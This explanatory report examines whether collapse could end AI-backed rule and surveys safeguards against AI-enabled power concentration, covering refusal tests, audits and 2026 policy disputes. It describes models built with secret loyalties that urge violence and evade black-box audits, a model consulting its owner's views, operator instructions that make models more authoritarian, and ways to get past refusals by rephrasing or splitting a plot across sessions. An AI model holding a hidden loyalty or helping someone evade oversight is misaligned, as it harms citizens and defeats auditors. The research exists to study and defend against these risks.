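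Other remains suggest that many people became poorer. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins found that good pottery and tiled roofs, which even some humble households had under Rome, became rare across much of the western empire. Cattle also became smaller. The collapse probably helped people whom Rome had mainly taxed or enslaved, and hurt those who made their living from its trade.

Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose central government fell in 1991. He told Wismayer that over the next decade maternal mortality dropped by 30%, mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by 20%. The figures resemble those in a 2007 article by the economist Peter Leeson, who compared 1985–90 with 2000–05 and found that 14 of 18 measures of development had improved.

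That comparison leaves out the years in between, when war and famine killed more than 200,000 people. The starting point was also unusually bad, because Siad Barre's dictatorship was fighting a civil war in the late 1980s and killed tens of thousands of civilians in the north. Money from Somalis abroad and foreign medical aid explain some of the later progress, and school enrolment and adult literacy fell. In 2010–12, when the country still had no effective national government, another famine killed about 260,000 people. Somalia's record is good evidence that a predatory government can be worse than none, but weak evidence that people generally gain when a state collapses.

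### Why breakdown is now a worse way out

Most people in the Roman world farmed, so a family could still grow food and draw water from a well without the emperor or his officials. In rich countries today, only a few percent of people farm, and they need fuel, machinery and spare parts. Factory-made nitrogen fertiliser supports nearly half of the world's population, and modern cities need electricity to pump and treat their water.

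These systems also need one another. A power station may need fuel deliveries, the lorries need diesel, and the refinery needs power. If a hospital depends on ten separate supplies and each has a 90% chance of arriving, it has only a 35% chance of receiving them all.

Puerto Rico gives some idea of what a long blackout does. Hurricane Maria cut off electricity to almost the whole island in September 2017, and some homes waited about eleven months to get it back. The government first attributed 64 deaths to the storm. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths over the following six months, when many people lost access to medical care and working equipment. Puerto Rico had a functioning government and help from the mainland, but after a general collapse, outside help might not be available.

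Kemp accepts that collapse has become more dangerous, partly because falling states can now leave nuclear weapons behind. He compares modern society to a ladder whose rungs have fallen away behind the climbers. AI would add to the danger if people stopped learning to run farms, power grids and hospitals without it. People who brought down an automated regime by disabling its data centres might also shut down their own food supply.

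Breakdown would not necessarily disperse power either. After past collapses, new rulers eventually took over the land and its farmers. If an automated state collapsed, the first group to restart its machines could have electricity, food and weapons while everyone else had none, and others would have little choice but to accept the group's terms.

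## Safeguards proposed against AI-enabled concentration

Most proposals aim to prevent an AI-backed ruler from emerging, because relying on collapse to end that rule would be so dangerous. In the past, anyone seeking absolute power needed soldiers and officials who might refuse, had to keep plots secret from the people carrying them out, faced rivals, and depended on the public's work. The proposals try to rebuild these checks for a world in which AI does much of the work.

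### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems should refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious official would. It contrasts these systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their operators and treat the law only as a source of risk. A henchman obeys the law only when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the benefit to its operator. If a crime is worth 10 to the operator and carries a 20% chance of a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 20 and the henchman won't commit it. If the operator gains control of the prosecutors and the chance falls to 5%, the expected penalty falls to 5 and the henchman will commit the crime.

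The case for law-following AI is strongest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials from being sued. O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone deploying AI there to show beforehand that it follows the law. Current models can read and reason about laws as written, whereas earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. Constitutional law and the core of criminal law matter most. The systems would not have to obey every law perfectly, and they could take some legal risk where the law is unclear.

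AI systems that follow the law would not stop every power grab. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal. The law can also be unclear in a crisis, for example when two people claim to have won an election and both give orders, and a ruler can change it. In March 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, after the police had arrested many of the deputies who would have voted against it. A law-following AI system would have had to decide whether that act was valid. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) also doubts that developers can make legal compliance last, and anyone who controls a model's parameters can try to train the model to stop complying.

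In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. The company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Under the constitution, Claude should judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check the result, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Claude should also support checks and balances even where the law does not require them.

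The constitution also contains an absolute ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. The ban covers only flagrant cases and does not direct Claude to stop other people's power grabs. If Claude is persuaded that one group should gain outsized power, it should treat this as a strong sign that someone has manipulated it.

Claude's refusals would not fully replace those of human staff, because copies of one model are likely to refuse or obey together. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can rewrite it. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that the language of constitutions and virtue risks hiding who has the power to shape the AI's behaviour. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, so a specialised military model could follow different rules.

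OpenAI relies more on company commitments. Its *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or erode civic participation. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if models chose which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Anthropic's approach could catch a power grab that no rule describes, but it gives more influence to whoever trains the model's judgment.

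### Tests of whether models refuse

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as identifying protest organisers or spreading disinformation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

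These differences almost disappeared when Hall asked the models for small code changes that served an obviously authoritarian purpose. Nearly every model complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. A human engineer could do the same, but might come to understand the project after months of working on it. A plotter could divide a large project among many AI sessions, none of which would reveal the whole plan. Forethought therefore recommends that developers not only train models to refuse, but also log how people use them and review the logs for suspicious patterns.

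In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 American and Chinese models for help with more ordinary struggles over power at work, in markets and in government. Each request gave a goal but no method, so the models could not refuse on the grounds that the method was illegal.

| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
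| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Sensitive requests that don't shift power | 20.3% |

The models seem to respond specifically to attempts to take power. They refused power grabs 6 percentage points more often than the sum of the first two rates would predict, and even more often when a whole society would lose out. The size of the affected group had no detectable effect on how often they refused sensitive requests that did not shift power.

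A refusal rate of 41% is not necessarily too low, because people can take power legitimately, for instance by winning an election. The differences between models are a bigger concern. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%, so someone plotting to take power could choose a model that rarely refuses. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which may have changed some answers.

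Someone with special access could do more than choose a different model. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple instruction from the operator, the organisation that deploys a model, made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. Hall acknowledges that tests of public models can't show what a government official or company executive could get a model to do. Repeated attempts can also get past refusals. If a model refuses 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a request a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

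### When refusal helps the ruler

A model that refuses requests may protect a ruler from citizens rather than the other way around. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country involved. Models from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign democracy or an invented place.

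The refusals depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government. The models refused requests to mobilise people more often than other political requests, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Research on Chinese censorship has similarly found that censors mainly target collective action. In Kuran's account of revolutions, each new protester can bring out others, which suggests why a government would fear anything that helps people gather. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether regulation caused the pattern, because developers in different countries also use different data and training methods.

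Models may also shield repressive governments abroad from criticism. In July 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reported tests of ten commercial models. The Board accessed them from Australia through services hosted mostly in the United States. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of governments in restrictive countries, compared with 14% for governments elsewhere.

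Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. An AI system that works for the police should refuse an illegal order to arrest a journalist, but one that works for the journalist should perhaps help her evade an unjust ban. Training every model to respect rules more strictly would improve the police system but make the journalist's worse.

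### Audits for secret loyalties

Refusal training does not help if a model only pretends to follow its rules. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) that one widely used model consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. In July 2025, users noticed similar behaviour in Grok 4, which searched for posts by Elon Musk, whose company built it. Such behaviour does not prove a secret loyalty, which must be intentional and undisclosed under the definition in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

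In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built three models that were secretly loyal to a politician, to test whether auditors could detect the loyalty. In about 70% of conversations where a user expressed extreme views that could benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. When the views did not fit that description, or would have helped a different politician, the models misbehaved in at most 2.5% of conversations.

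Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their outputs. They questioned each model directly, started its answers for it, and had it write both sides of a conversation. Auditors who did not know whom the model served never detected the loyalty with these methods, even if they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best result on the main models was 5 successes in 30 attempts.

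That small success rate could still be useful, because auditors can guess who might want a loyal AI. A list of 50 suspects could include the developer's executives, senior politicians and foreign leaders. If naming the right person exposes the loyalty in 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, 30 attempts per suspect would have about a 96% chance of finding it. Testing all 50 would take 1,500 attempts, which is easy to automate. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples with more ordinary data, the loyalty survived and the detection rate fell to 0–3%.

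*AuditBench* (2026) gives more encouraging results for audits based on outputs. In tests on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, AI investigators did best with tools for questioning the models and less well with tools for inspecting their internal workings. A loyalty that appears only under rare conditions is probably harder to find than a habit that affects many conversations.

Checking the training data worked better in Lamerton and Roger's study. They had another AI model rate samples of 100 training conversations for anything worrying, and it picked out harmful examples even when they were a small share of the data. At the lowest share tested, 3.125%, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one harmful example.

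Auditors who check only a sample of a model's training data could miss an attack, because an attacker might need very few documents. Lamerton and Roger cite research by Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If 250 such documents were hidden among a million, a random sample of 100 would have only a 2.5% chance of including one. Auditors would need to sample about 12,000 for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the document when they saw it. Checking all of the data with AI would be better, provided the developer gave them the real data.

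### Access, secrecy and whistleblowers

Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to the training data, the code and its history, and the model's internal workings, because the person with the most to hide may otherwise control what auditors see. It also suggests dividing development among separate teams, so that no executive can alter a model without others noticing. Developers could compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places. Checking the model against its fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not tampering that happened before the fingerprint was computed.

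Governments have a similar conflict of interest. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* observes that every US institution able to evaluate the most capable models belongs to the executive branch. They have good reasons to check the models for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to check for loyalty to the president they work for. Forethought proposes also sharing information with legislators from all major parties, so that members of the opposition could look for loyalty to the president.

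Employees can expose what auditors miss if they have secure ways to report it and protection from retaliation. This safeguard depends on people still doing the work. Forethought suggests that AI systems asked to help with a coup could alert independent parties, and that employees should keep some influence over development even once AI could replace them.

### Keeping rivals strong

Exposing a plot is of little use if nobody can resist it, so Forethought proposes that several independent groups have access to the most capable AI. How widely each ability is shared would depend on how dangerous it is. Most people could have AI that is good at planning and strategy. Cyber abilities would go first to those who defend important systems, and several government bodies would oversee military ones. Employees and auditors would have AI that can do AI research, so that no one could give an AI a secret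 loyalty too sophisticated for others to find.

Wider access makes a coup harder but misuse easier. If each organisation with a dangerous system has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, a hundred such organisations have a 63% chance of at least one leak in a given year. For this reason, Forethought suggests sharing the most dangerous abilities with a limited number of trusted bodies. Open-weight release widens access the most, but a developer can't take back the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

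Buying military AI from several suppliers can make it harder to seize power through secretly disloyal systems, but it raises the chance that at least one system is disloyal. Suppose an army has three AI suppliers, each with an independent 5% chance of having a secret loyalty, and a plotter needs two of the three systems to seize power. The chance that at least two are disloyal is about 0.7%, compared with 5% if the army relied on one supplier. But if a single disloyal system could do serious damage, using three raises the risk to about 14%. Using several suppliers also doesn't help if all three systems openly obey the president. Forethought therefore also recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, for instance by requiring several officials to approve major orders.

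Countries can also check one another. Forethought gives the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for sharing decisions internationally. In it, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against other countries without each other's consent. Britain gave up its right to withhold consent in 1948, when it needed American aid to rebuild. A country would be in a stronger position than Britain was if it had its own computing capacity or controlled something that AI developers needed, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips.

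Some governments might instead want to merge their country's AI developers into one national project. Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. The project would have no competitors able to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the army and the government would depend on one supplier. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's new principles also oppose concentrating power in a few companies. This commitment would be more convincing if someone outside OpenAI could enforce it.

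### AI taxes, ownership and citizen juries

None of these measures would restore the leverage people had as workers. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax on the use of AI. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and developers already bill for them. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect 10 cents for every $1 worth of tokens a customer used. The company running the data centre would check the developer's figures, estimate the tax from average usage if that failed, and inspect the model's operation as a last resort. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

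A token tax would raise little at first. A 10% tax on all of the $30 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reached in early 2026 would raise $3 billion, or less than 0.1% of US federal revenue. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to make other products, so a carmaker that replaced its staff with AI would pay no token tax, even though its former workers would no longer pay income tax. Broader taxes on consumption or profits would raise more. People who ran open-weight models on their own computers would also be hard to tax, so wider access to AI could reduce the revenue.

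An AI tax could also create the dependence it is meant to prevent, because a government that relied on token taxes for revenue would need AI companies more than it needed its citizens, much as an oil state needs its wells. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax before they lose the incentive to look after people. Irwin and colleagues also consider the objection that the countries where the leading AI companies are based could block it.

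Broad ownership would give people income directly. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's highest court ruled that he could. The next governor won office after promising to restore the full payment. Alaskans could fight the cut because they could vote, and votes would matter just as much if the income came from AI.

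At a Stanford event in April 2026, Luke Kemp proposed giving citizen juries a say over dangerous technologies. According to Stanford's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*, experts would brief the juries, and companies would no longer make decisions about risks to humanity's survival alone. Ancient Athens similarly used lotteries to assign public duties and limit the power of its elite.

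A jury chosen by lot is hard to bribe or pack in advance because nobody knows who will serve. It might be easier to influence once it meets. AI is already more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations, so whoever chose the experts or supplied the jury's AI advisers could shape the result. A jury could make officials accountable to more people, but it would need a legislature or court to enforce its decisions, so it could not by itself stop a ruler who ignored them.

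### Who gained a veto in 2026

Several disputes and proposals in 2026 showed who could already stop whom, and who wanted that power.

| Event or proposal | Who could block what |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War | Anthropic could withhold some uses of its own models |
| June export-control order | The US government could stop the release of models |
| State laws | States could demand information and impose fines |
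| Amodei's plan | The US government could block risky training |
| Altman and Brockman's plan | Developers could hold one another to agreed limits |

In February the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hall quotes Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department.

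Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the government a warning shot. Anthropic could refuse to provide a service, as an official can refuse an order, but the government could punish it and buy from a competitor. Using several suppliers protects an army if one company's AI has a secret loyalty. But it also lets a government turn to a less scrupulous supplier, so one company's refusal will do little unless others refuse too.

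Critics of Anthropic's position object that voters did not choose the company's executives. Hall sets out the argument that elected governments and the legal system already decide which uses of a technology are acceptable, and that private companies should not overrule them. This argument is weakest when an elected government is trying to escape legal and democratic controls. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, notes that Claude's constitution did not cover the military's version of the model. The refusal in February therefore came from the company's leaders, not the AI.

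OpenAI has since set out principles for its national security work that address the same problem. In them, OpenAI acknowledges that it "is not elected" and leaves many decisions about force and privacy to democratic governments. The principles also rule out mass domestic surveillance, decisions about arrest or the use of force made without appropriate human judgment, and the use of AI to evade elections or oversight. However, they define mass domestic surveillance partly as monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", so a government that legally authorised broad surveillance with some limits could argue that the ban did not apply.

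The government can also make a company withdraw its models, as it showed in June. An executive order that month created a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. A secret process like this could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it could also let officials reward companies that cooperate with them politically.

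State laws take a more open approach. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers since January 2026. From January 2027, New York will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These rules give the public and rival politicians information that the federal government might prefer to withhold. They would do more to prevent a coup if auditors also had to check AI models for secret loyalties.

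In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a stronger federal role. His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait could slow a leading developer enough for competitors to catch up. If AI could build its successor in 30 days, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations in a year from about twelve to three. But a foreign developer that did not wait could overtake all those that did. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulation would benefit the companies it covers.

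Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed later that month that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they would measure ability by how well a model predicts text. A shared limit would also reduce the leading developer's advantage, because slower developers could reach it while the leader waited. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. A developer could exceed the agreed limit while appearing to respect it.

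Amodei's plan would give more power to the government, which already has an army and police, so it would be safest if courts and legislators could overrule the officials in charge. Altman and Brockman's plan would leave more power with a few companies, which might keep to the agreement only while it suited them.

### Whether powerful people could remove the safeguards

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. For example, a president could dismiss the auditors, and a chief executive could order engineers to retrain a model that refused to cooperate. Forethought still expects the safeguards to help, because no single person can cancel a law or a contract that others enforce, and removing a well-established safeguard would attract attention. Some leaders might also never consider a coup if they saw no easy opportunity.

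The British crown kept to the settlement of 1688 partly because it needed money from Parliament every year. A similar check on a leader with AI-enabled power would be a supplier, a court or a foreign government that controlled something the leader needed and could not quickly replace. Control over chips or electricity might provide this check for a while, but automation could gradually make the leader less dependent on outsiders.

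Powerful people have a selfish reason to accept safeguards while nobody is clearly ahead. Imagine ten leaders who each value their present position at 1, absolute power at 5 and losing everything at 0. If each has a 10% chance of winning a struggle for control, the struggle is worth 0.5 to each of them, and all ten should prefer safeguards. If one of them comes to think his chance is 30%, the struggle is worth 1.5 to him, and he has a reason to remove the safeguards.

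Any agreement on safeguards needs to come before one person or company gains a large lead. Forethought wants safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and warns that badly executed plans could backfire.
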